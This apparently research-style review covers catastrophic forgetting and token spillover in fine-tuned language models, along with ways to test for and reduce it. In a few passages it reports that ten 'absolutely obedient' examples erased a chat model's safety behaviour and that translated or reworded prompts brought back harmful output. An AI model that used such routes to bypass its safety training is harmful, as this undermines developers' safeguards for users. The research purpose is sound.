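In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue that a model implicitly infers which task it faces, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, so the model misidentifies the task. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) contrast this skewed inference with the erasure of capabilities.

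One way to write the idea is as a weighted average over the tasks $t$ that a prompt $x$ might be setting:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Fine-tuning distorts the weights $p(t \mid x)$ but leaves the answers within each task, $p(y \mid x, t)$, largely alone. Suppose that a model gives a 2% chance that a question about Peru's capital is really a request for an action token, and that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of that reading by 500. The chance rises to about 91%, and "Lima" nearly disappears from the output, although the model would still say "Lima" whenever it took the prompt for a question. Now suppose that a rewritten prompt looks so unlike a game that the initial odds are only one in 10,000. The same factor of 500 then raises the chance of the wrong reading to only 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

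Kotha and colleagues tested the account with prompts that looked less like the fine-tuning data but required the same ability. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring what fine-tuning contributes to a reply, describes the main version of this test, in which the researchers translated prompts into languages with little written material. The fine-tuning data presumably did not cover these languages. The models regained some of their capacity for in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Translation of this kind would normally make a prompt harder, so the recovery is hard to explain if the ability had been erased. The translated prompts also made the models more likely to produce harmful content.

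Less drastic changes sometimes work too. Yang and colleagues recovered some of the missing summaries by rewording the prompts. Harmon and colleagues found that models given extra training on code could answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer buried in the code. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, but they are not always enough. mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" even when the prompt contained a worked example.

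The new prompt can also be made of trained vectors instead of words. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) used such a prompt to bring a chat-tuned TinyLlama's loss almost back to the original model's. But the chat model had lost little of its earlier ability to begin with, so this is a mild test.

### Old answers that return after a little training

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

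Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts were gone by taking copies of the model from different stages of the new training, retraining each for one pass over half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. Accuracy on the test half was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies from the end of the new training, at step 62,500. The retraining did not include the test answers, so the model must have kept them. It had lost what they call *task alignment*, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. However, one pass over half of such a large question set is a substantial amount of retraining, and the experiment doesn't show how little would have been enough.

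Their safety experiment used far less data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten more examples, in which it refused harmful requests, raised the score to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the earlier ability survived than it seems, because the score covers only harmful requests. A model that had simply learned to refuse everything would also score well, much as the tool-calling model with the stock refusal did on irrelevant requests.

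Zheng and colleagues then compared the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 training steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in a markedly different space, especially in the bottom layers (those nearest the input) and the input embeddings.

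Freezing those layers kept more of the old ability accessible. With the bottom seven frozen and training stopped early, the model answered 44% of the old questions, compared with 11% when all layers could change, and it learned the new people equally well. Mixing in 20% of the old data preserved 77%. Since retraining could recover 96%, changes in the bottom layers explain only part of the collapse. But in a separate test that taught models new facts in successive batches, freezing six layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%.

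### Removing part of the weight change

Retraining always leaves some doubt about whether the new examples restored the old ability or taught it again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), the old facts came back without any retraining on them.

The researchers trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for A came from one half of the list of possible answers, and the answers for B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A's facts only declined slowly. Action tokens are an extreme case of answers drawn from a small part of the possible outputs, so this collapse is probably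 closely related to token spillover.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shared offset, which builds up because the inputs for all the facts have a part in common. The offset favors the new answers everywhere but barely changes the differences between old facts. When they subtracted the average change in the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

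The recovery depends on a normalization step, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large offset leaves less of that length for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the offset makes them harder to predict, so training shrinks it.

When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on invented people with random attributes, its recall of old facts fell and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. They suggest that the offset stayed useful because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. By the same reasoning, an offset towards "action1" should last if "action1" is nearly always the right answer in training, but nobody has tested this.

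They also removed from the change in each weight matrix the single direction in which it had changed most. This restored most of the missing facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo some of the training, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its recall of new facts was the same.

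*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) describes repairs to larger models that had trained on short-answer tasks, with every weight free to change during training. The most dramatic case is Qwen3.5-4B after training on MedQA, a set of four-option medical questions. The table shows two of the repairs compared in the paper. The paper's own method kept only the largest components of each weight change and discarded the rest as noise. The other method averaged the old and new weights.

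| Test | Expected answer | Before training | After training | Noise removed | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Choice | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| MMLU | Choice | 60.4% | 75.5% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| HellaSwag | Choice | 50.6% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| TriviaQA | Short text | 47.7% | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Math-500 | Worked solution | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
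| GSM8K | Worked solution | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |

Scores rose on tasks where the answer was a choice between options and fell on all the others. This would fit a model that had begun answering math problems with a bare letter, but Abro and Tahir do not report what the wrong answers looked like. Training for short answers doesn't always lower math scores. The same model trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, still scored 91% on GSM8K.

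Oddly, Palit and colleagues restored abilities by removing the largest component of each weight change, while Abro and Tahir did so by keeping the largest ones. Simple averaging worked slightly better still on GSM8K, so the damage need not lie in the noise. Perhaps any substantial reduction of the change is enough to make the trained answers rank below the right ones again. Abro and Tahir's repair is also a less direct test of whether the earlier ability survived fine-tuning. In one matrix they examined, it kept 30 of 3,072 components and returned the rest to their original values, so some of the recovered ability may have come from the restored weights.

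*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by leaving the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adding a small network that corrects the final hidden state. With this network, models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests. The network is about 0.13% of the model's size, too small to contain much general knowledge. However, its training included labeled examples of general tasks, so it may have supplied some of the skill it appeared to recover.

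### Abilities that training does wear away

A model can stop using an ability early in fine-tuning and lose it only much later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other half in their output. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and their hidden states still represented dropped and kept versions of the same structure as equivalent. These abilities faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

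The two losses also respond differently to the learning rate $\eta$. While the training data keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random differences between batches push it back and forth, so it drifts by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to

$$t_{\text{push}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_{\text{drift}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

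Luo and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to change a model's output is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number needed to destroy the internal structure behind its earlier ability is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a third of the learning rate, the output takes three times as many steps to change, and the ability takes nine times as many to disappear. When they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already well suppressed, the internal structure still degraded on the same schedule, which supports their view that random drift causes the degradation.

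The same order of events occurred in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. If French text returned to the training data around then, the model recovered the language at once, but after the internal changes set in, it relearned French much less readily. In two existing code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this separation between the loss of behavior and the internal changes appeared only in limited cases. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, so the timing may differ under reinforcement learning like that used for "action1" and "action2".

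A model can also lose an ability because it lacks the capacity to keep it while learning something new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained six-million-parameter models on text and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. Learning to choose between two strings should take far less capacity than learning a language, so lack of capacity probably isn't why a chat model loses its answer about Peru.

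### What a recovered answer means for a deployed model

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "action2" when asked for Peru's capital, but "Lima" when the tester rewords the question. The knowledge survives, and the model may be easy to repair. But users who send the original wording will still get "action2". The failure rate that matters is the one on the prompts the deployed system receives, in the template it uses, and a good score on reworded prompts doesn't measure that.

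If rewording a prompt can bring back a lost answer, it may also bring back behavior that the developer trained the model to stop. The translated prompts did this with harmful content.

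## How can one test a fine-tuned model for it?

Spillover appears on prompts outside the fine-tuning task, so a test has to use such prompts. It also has to show that the fine-tuning produced the answers, and not some older habit of the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts.
2. Arrange the prompts as a ladder from the trained prompt to ordinary questions, removing one feature at a time.
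3. Where a prompt offers a choice, try four versions of the options: the trained tokens, fresh tokens, the trained tokens with their meanings swapped, and the trained tokens in a different order.
4. Let the models write freely, and record both the text and the probability of the trained tokens.
5. Repeat the test on models trained with different random seeds.

### Why the base model has to take the same test

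Models can favor some labels before being fine-tuned to use them. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words. Each prompt contained example sentences, each followed by a one-word label, and then a new sentence to label. With eight examples in alternating order and the labels "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" for practically every sentence. With "strong" and "weak", all five used both labels about equally.

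If one of these models were fine-tuned to answer "circle" or "square" and then favored "circle" on unrelated questions, the training might not be the cause. Word frequency would not have reliably predicted the bias either. Where one label word was much more common than the other, the models that settled on a single label chose the more common one in only 7 of 14 cases.

A baseline from one prompt may not hold for another. The model iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe" when the prompt had no examples, but always answered "unsafe" when it had four or more. With ten or more alternating examples, Llama-3 answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time when the number of examples was even, and 28% to 44% of the time when it was odd. A test should therefore use exactly the same prompts for the base model and the fine-tuned model.

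An accuracy score can miss this kind of bias. On a test with equal numbers of both labels, a model that always answers "circle" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. Guo and Yuan therefore also measured the difference between the two labels' logits, which equals the logarithm of their odds:

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

This measure also helps when the base model seldom gives a legal answer. Tennant and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma model mostly failed to give one when the game prompt included the table of points. Its few legal answers would be weak evidence of which option it tends to choose. A tester can instead start the model's reply with the word "action" and compare the logits of "1" and "2" as the next token.

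Even a clear difference between the two models doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how their other traits shifted. They also trained three copies of each model on neutral data, written in the same way but meant to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the neutral training shifted traits about half as much as the typical spillover from trait training. The side effects of trait training also tended to make this model more like the version without instruction training, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of that training.

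These results concern traits that another language model scored, not action tokens, and Hunter and colleagues trained for each trait with only one seed, but the same kind of control would work here. A developer could train another copy of the base model on the same game prompts for the same number of steps, with varied sentences as the answers. If that copy also starts giving curt replies to ordinary questions, the action tokens are probably not the cause. In reinforcement learning, the developer could also train a copy that earns the same reward for either legal answer. It would learn to use the tokens without learning which one to prefer, so comparing it with the main model would help separate the effects of learning the format from those of learning a preference.

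### A ladder of prompts

The ladder below is for a model trained on the "action1" and "action2" game.

| Rung | Prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training prompt, with a new previous round | Nothing else |
| 2 | The same prompt without the table | No points |
| 3 | "Choose action1 or action2. Do not explain. Your answer:" | No game |
| 4 | A table of train times, then "Name the faster train. Do not explain. Your answer:" | New subject, and no action tokens |
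| 5 | The same question with the times in a sentence | No table |
| 6 | The same question without "Do not explain. Your answer:" | No answer instruction |
| 7 | "Describe what to consider when choosing between two trains." | No short answer |

The first three rungs offer the action tokens, so they can reveal a preference between those tokens. Token spillover can appear only from the fourth rung on. The fourth rung has the first prompt about trains, and it brings back a table to make that prompt look as much like the training prompt as possible.

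Removing one feature at a time shows which feature triggers the failure. If "action2" appears on rungs 4 and 5 but not on rung 6, the answer instruction is probably responsible. Rung 7 keeps little of the training format except the chat template, so if "action2" still appears there, the tester can vary what surrounds the question, for example by adding a system prompt or asking the question later in a conversation.

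Each rung needs many different questions, because small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's reply. The tester can use the ladder to locate a trigger, but also needs a sample of real user requests to estimate how often users will encounter it.

### String, meaning or place?

On the rungs that offer a choice, a steady preference can have several causes, and the four versions of the options help to separate them. Take a selfish model whose training prompts listed "action1" (cooperate) first in the table and "action2" (defect) second. The swapped version exchanges the two labels but leaves the points in place, so "action2" now means cooperate and comes first. The reordered version moves each label together with its points, so "action2" still means defect but comes first. With the fresh labels, the first label in each pair means cooperate.

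| If the model follows ... | Meanings swapped | Order reversed | "action3" or "action4" | "red" or "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trained string | "action2" | "action2" | No steady choice | No steady choice |
| the meaning | "action1" | "action2" | "action4" | "blue" |
| the place in the table | "action1" | "action1" | "action4" | "blue" |
| the higher number | "action2" | "action2" | "action4" | No steady choice |
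| a bias it had before fine-tuning | Same as base model | Same as base model | Same as base model | Same as base model |

No single column separates all the explanations. When the options are labeled "red" and "blue", for example, a model that has learned to defect gives the same answer as one that picks the second option. Also reversing the order of the colors would separate the two, so it is useful to combine the versions as well as run each one alone.

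Tennant and colleagues found signs that models choose labels by position when they rearranged the table for "action3" and "action4". Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. Reversing both put the cooperative label where the selfish one had been, and the models trained on game points then chose the cooperative label about as often as they had previously chosen the selfish one. In the meaning-swap test, by contrast, the selfish model kept choosing "action2" after it moved to a new position. Perhaps models choose the trained string when it is available and rely more on position when it isn't.

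Real models rarely follow one rule perfectly, so it helps to measure how strong each preference is. Suppose a model chooses "action2" 95% of the time when it means "defect" and 90% of the time when it means "cooperate". (These numbers are invented.) On average it chooses that string 92.5% of the time, whatever it means. Chance would be 50%, so its preference for the string is

$$\frac{95 + 90}{2} - 50 = 42.5 \text{ points}$$

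To find its preference for the meaning, count how often it defects. It does so 95% of the time in the first version. In the second version, defecting requires "action1", which it chooses only 10% of the time. Its preference for defecting is therefore

$$\frac{95 + 10}{2} - 50 = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The model has mostly learned to write "action2", but a tester who ran only the first version would see it defect 95% of the time and might conclude that it had learned to be selfish. A model that had learned the meaning equally well might choose "action2" 95% of the time in the first version and 5% in the second, which gives a preference of 45 points for defecting and none for the string.

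One should repeat the calculation for the base model. If it chose "action2" 60% of the time in the first version and 58% in the second, its preference for the string would already be 9 points, and fine-tuning would have added 33.5. These percentages should include only legal answers. Each version should also use both table orders equally often, because otherwise a tendency to choose the second option could be mistaken for a preference for a string or a meaning.

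Percentages are less useful for comparing very strong preferences, because they have little room to rise near 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Hunter and colleagues converted their trait scores to a log-odds scale for this reason, and a tester can do the same with the two rates above.

### What to record

Counting stray answers alone can miss a model that is close to failing. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "action2" on an ordinary question from one in a million to one in a thousand, a rise of about 7 logits. A sample of 300 replies would still have about a 74% chance of containing no "action2". Another rise of 7 logits would make the model answer "action2" about half the time.

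The tester should also record the probability of each trained token at the start of the reply, and how far its logit is below that of the most likely ordinary token. If an action consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The first token's probability alone can mislead, since a word like "action" can also begin an ordinary sentence.

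The tester needs the text of the replies as well as this number, because a trained token can also appear later in a reply. A search should cover the whole reply and compare complete strings. In Guo and Yuan's tests, some models' vocabularies split the label "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that checked only the first token would have marked correct answers as invalid. The tester should also use the deployed system's sampling settings. Suppose a trained token has a 40% probability of starting a reply, and another token is more likely. Software that always picks the most likely token will never start with the trained one, but a system that samples often will.

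Restricting the output to legal tokens makes a test easier to score, but it can hide the failure. If the prompt offers "action3" and "action4" and the model would have answered "action1", the restriction forces it to choose one of the two legal answers, and the model appears to follow the prompt. On an ordinary question, restricting the output to the trained tokens can make a working model look over-fitted. For example, a model might give "Lima" a probability of 99.8%, "action1" 0.1% and "action2" 0.01%. If it may answer only with an action token, it will answer "action1" about 91% of the time.

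The tester should also count trained tokens separately from refusals, empty replies and ordinary wrong answers, which are not direct evidence of token spillover.

### How often, and how sure?

The *spillover rate* is how often trained tokens appear in a fine-tuned model's replies to prompts that do not call for them, minus how often they appear in the base model's replies to the same prompts:

$$S = \frac{k_{\text{fine-tuned}} - k_{\text{base}}}{n}$$

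Here $n$ is the number of prompts and each $k$ is the number of replies that contain a trained token. If the fine-tuned model gives 15 such replies to 300 prompts and the base model gives 3, the spillover rate is 4%. The base model's count will usually be zero for an odd string like "action1", but it may be higher for "True" or "No" because these words occur in ordinary answers. In that case, the tester can count only the replies that consist entirely of a trained token.

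Finding no trained tokens at all doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 independent prompts would still find none about 5% of the time, since

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If a model produces no failures in 300 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, that would be 10,000 failures daily. About 3,000 prompts without a failure would lower the limit to 0.1%. The prompts also need to vary, because asking the same question 300 times gives a good estimate for that question but little information about others.

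The tester should report a rate for each rung or kind of prompt, because an overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives separate counts of what it calls code spillover for adapters on four models. The Qwen adapter's count was 15 out of 15 on prompts about power-seeking but 7 out of 15 on harmless questions. Such small groups give only rough estimates, since 7 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 73%. Converting these counts to spillover rates would also require subtracting the counts for the models without adapters.

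A test should cover several training runs, however many prompts it uses. Two runs with the same data and settings can end differently because the random seed affects the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model tries. If four runs have a spillover rate of 0% and a fifth has 20%, the average of 4% describes none of them. The tester should report each run, including failed ones. Tennant and colleagues left out occasional runs in which the model never learned to give a legal answer. This failure happened in about one in six of their early runs.

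Supporting a claim about a training method requires runs with several random seeds. A developer who only wants to know whether one finished model is safe to deploy has to test that model, regardless of the results from other runs.

### Looking inside the two models

A ladder of prompts can find only the failures that its prompts trigger. Another kind of test compares the hidden states of the two models on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this comparison often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even to an investigator who has never seen the training data. The method works as follows:

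1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, take the hidden state from the middle layer of each model and subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Average these differences over all the samples, separately for each position. What remains is a shift that the fine-tuned model applies even to unrelated text.
3. Turn each average difference into a list of words. One way is to pass it through the model's final layer, as if it were a normal hidden state. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model then predicts.
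4. Add a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answers ordinary requests, and read what it writes. This is known as *steering*. The strength is as high as possible without making the text incoherent.

Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice, and six to give hints about a secret word in a game. One was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. Depending on the model and the type of training, about 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the subject of the training. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking tips wrote about a cake-baking method.

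To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Other agents had only the models' ordinary replies to the same 20 requests. Some agents could also send prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. Another language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly the right subject and a 4 required specific details.

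| Clues from hidden states | Prompts the agent could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents with clues did far better even when they could not question the models. The comparison depends on automated grading, but three grading models largely agreed.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of over-fitting. If all the training documents share a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this on three models by taking the part of the hidden state that lay along the average difference and replacing it with the base model's value. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift had been hurting those predictions. The third, Gemma3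 1B, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on it.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding a tenth as much web text made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.

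None of these models was trained to answer with action tokens, so we don't know how well the method would detect them. To try it, a tester would take the average difference in the last layer, just before the reply begins, as the shared offset $b$, then compute $w_v \cdot b$ for each trained token, ignoring normalization. The last layer may be a better place to look than the middle one. In two small models, Minder and colleagues found more relevant words in the last layer, although steering worked best from the middle.

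A readable trace doesn't mean that a model will misbehave. Steering amplifies the shift, so the text it produces may be very different from what the model would write without it. The agents that relied on ordinary replies often failed to identify the subject, even with 50 prompts, so a model can have a clear trace but seldom reveal it in conversation. For action tokens, the shift could make "action1" more likely on every prompt without making it more likely than the right answer.

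The absence of a trace does not rule out a problem either. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the bad-advice training, the traces weakened, but the models still gave misaligned answers. The subject of the advice affected the rate of these answers far more than the mixing did. General chat training changes how a model replies to almost everything, yet it left little or no readable trace in the three models that the researchers compared before and after it.

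## Which choices of training data and action names reduce it?

A developer who finds spillover can change how the training prompts look, the names of the actions, or the other training data. Some of these changes weaken the model's preference for one string over another, while others keep the trained tokens out of ordinary answers. A change that helps with one problem may not help with the other. Most of the experiments measured success at the trained task or loss of general ability, so they give only indirect evidence about spillover.

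### Several wordings of the same prompt

If every training prompt has the same wording, a model can learn to base its choices on features such as where the goal appears. Using several wordings makes those cues unreliable, which should make the model rely more on the content.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, tested this on agents trained with PPO in two text environments. In BabyAI-Text, the agent moves around a grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a house by choosing from a list of actions. The researchers wrote the same information in four ways: as separate lines, as those lines reordered, between XML-like tags, and as a paragraph. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps with five seeds.

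Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters, trained only on the first wording, succeeded more than 90% of the time on that wording in TWC-Medium. Switching to another wording cut success by over 30% in the worst cases, the prose version in TWC-Medium and the tagged version in BabyAI-Text. Success also fell for larger models, from 90% to between 72% and 79% for LLaMA 7B and from 93% to as low as 74% for the 2.7-billion-parameter Flan-T5. One agent, given the tagged version, alternated between two actions four times before it found the right ones.

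The table shows average success over all four wordings.

| Environment | Flan-T5 size | No training | One wording | Four wordings | One wording plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium | 78M | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| TWC-Medium | 780M | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| BabyAI-Text | 78M | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| BabyAI-Text | 780M | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

Agents trained on four wordings performed more evenly across wordings than agents trained on one. However, after the same number of steps, they did not reach the peak performance that single-wording agents reached on the wording used in their training.

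The last column adds a *contrastive loss*, a training term that acts on the model's internal vectors. Let $z_i(s)$ be the vector for situation $s$ in wording $i$. For a second wording $j$ and a different situation $s'$, the term is

$$\max\big(0,\; \|z_i(s) - z_j(s)\|^2 - \|z_i(s) - z_i(s')\|^2 + 1\big)$$

The contrastive term reaches zero once two wordings of one situation are closer together than two situations in one wording, by a margin of 1. The agents earned rewards only on the first wording, but the contrastive term used all four. On a fifth wording that no agent had seen, agents trained with the term succeeded 92% and 86% of the time for the two Flan-T5 models and 76% for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Agents trained on four wordings without the term succeeded 77%, 80% and 66% of the time, respectively.

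The similarity between vectors may explain this. Before training, vectors for different situations in the same wording had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while vectors for the same situation in two wordings averaged only 0.38 to 0.55. Training on four wordings barely changed these figures, but the contrastive loss raised the second to between 0.81 and 0.94.

None of these results measure whether action tokens spill over into other prompts. Aissi and colleagues computed probabilities over the permitted actions alone, so an agent could not answer with anything else. They also asked questions about household objects. Accuracy stayed at about 49% after training on one prompt wording and rose to 63% with the contrastive loss. This is mildly reassuring, but the questions concerned the same household setting as the training.

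Varied wording helps a skill work on more prompts but doesn't teach the model when not to use it, and it could even make token spillover worse. Training continues until the model gives legal answers in every wording, so it raises the probability of the action tokens on four kinds of prompt instead of one. The model may then answer a travel question with an action token if the question is laid out in any of the four styles.

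### New strings and new meanings

Suppose that "action1" means cooperating in half the training prompts and defecting in the other half, and that each prompt explains which is which. A model that ignores the explanation can do no better than give each string a probability of one half. Its average supervised loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

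and only by reading the explanation can it get lower. In reinforcement learning the pressure may be weaker. With the payoffs from the "action1" experiment and a cooperating opponent, a selfish model that always answers "action2" would average 3.5 points, while one that reads the table would earn 4. That half point is small beside the penalty for illegal answers, so the model would probably learn the format well before it learned to read the table.

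Swapping the strings' meanings removes the reason to prefer either one, but training still raises the probability of both because they are still the only right answers. Reducing token spillover this way requires many different strings, so that no single one gains much. The strings also need different first tokens, because a thousand labels from "action1" to "action1000" would still raise the probability of "action" on every example. The developer also has to shuffle the order of the options, or the model can learn to favor a position instead.

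*Symbol tuning* applies this idea to classification. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instructions from 22 datasets and replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary ones drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 worked examples per class, and the model could work out what the labels meant only from these examples. The researchers trained versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on this data and tested them on 11 new tasks, with arbitrary labels not used in training.

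| Model | Natural labels, instructions | Natural labels only | Arbitrary labels, instructions | Arbitrary labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The figures are average accuracies before and after symbol tuning. All three models became much better at using unfamiliar labels, but the smallest lost six to seven points on tasks with natural labels.

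Wei and colleagues also ran something close to a meaning-swap test, in which the worked examples labeled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Before symbol tuning, the models mostly ignored the swap and scored far below chance. Symbol tuning made them rely less on the labels' usual meanings and raised their accuracy by 26.5 to 34 points, but on average it was still not significantly above chance.

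The study included tasks whose answers are lists of numbers or binary strings, and scores on these rose by 3.6 to 18.2 points. A model that had started answering everything with a label would have done worse, so severe token spillover seems unlikely, although the study did not count stray labels in ordinary conversation.

The variety of tasks mattered as well as the variety of labels. Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets lowered accuracy on tasks with natural labels, so a developer who has just one game to train on may see the same loss. The procedure otherwise needs little training, since most of the change came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When Wei and colleagues mixed in ordinary instruction data, a 16% share of symbol-tuning data produced most of the gains, but the model kept getting better at following swapped labels as that share increased.

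*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) keeps the label strings and changes their definitions between batches. In one batch the class "neutral" means any hint of approval or happiness, and in another it means criticism or sadness. That model labels speech, and Wei and colleagues' models were not agents either. Tennant and colleagues trained one agent with swapped labels, but they kept the same swap for the whole run, so the model could still rely on the string.

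### Codes, reserved tokens or plain words

The name of an action affects how far training has to raise it. Suppose that on the training prompts a name starts $g$ logits below the likeliest ordinary reply, and training lifts it to $m$ logits above. On some other prompt it starts $g'$ below. By the output-layer formula, an overlap of $c$ lifts it there by $c(g+m)$, so it becomes the likeliest reply if

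$$c > \frac{g'}{g+m}$$

With invented numbers and $m = 5$:

| Name | $g$ | $g'$ | Overlap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserved token that the model has never used | 25 | 25 | 0.83 |
| A common answer, such as "True" | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| A phrase that suits only the training prompts | 3 | 20 | 2.5 |

If hidden states have equal length, the overlap can't exceed 1, so the last name would never take over. On this account, the safest name is one that the training prompts already make likely and other prompts do not. Rarity alone gives less protection, because training has to raise a rare token further and some of that increase spreads to other prompts. Listing the permitted actions in the prompt should also help if the base model already follows instructions, because their names are then likely before fine-tuning.

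One practical advantage of reserved tokens is that an operator can block them outside the trained task, because no ordinary answer needs them, whereas blocking "True" would damage normal replies.

Meaningful names also make the task easier to learn. In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads text and images, to control simulated agents. One version wrote "pick apple", and another wrote an arbitrary number string such as "5 3" for the same action. With meaningful names, the success rate was 51% at rearranging household objects, 14 points higher than with numbers, and 40% on BabyAI, 11 points higher.

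Reinforcement learning on the household task failed unless a filter restricted the output to valid actions. Szot and colleagues measured only task success, so their results provide no direct evidence about spillover.

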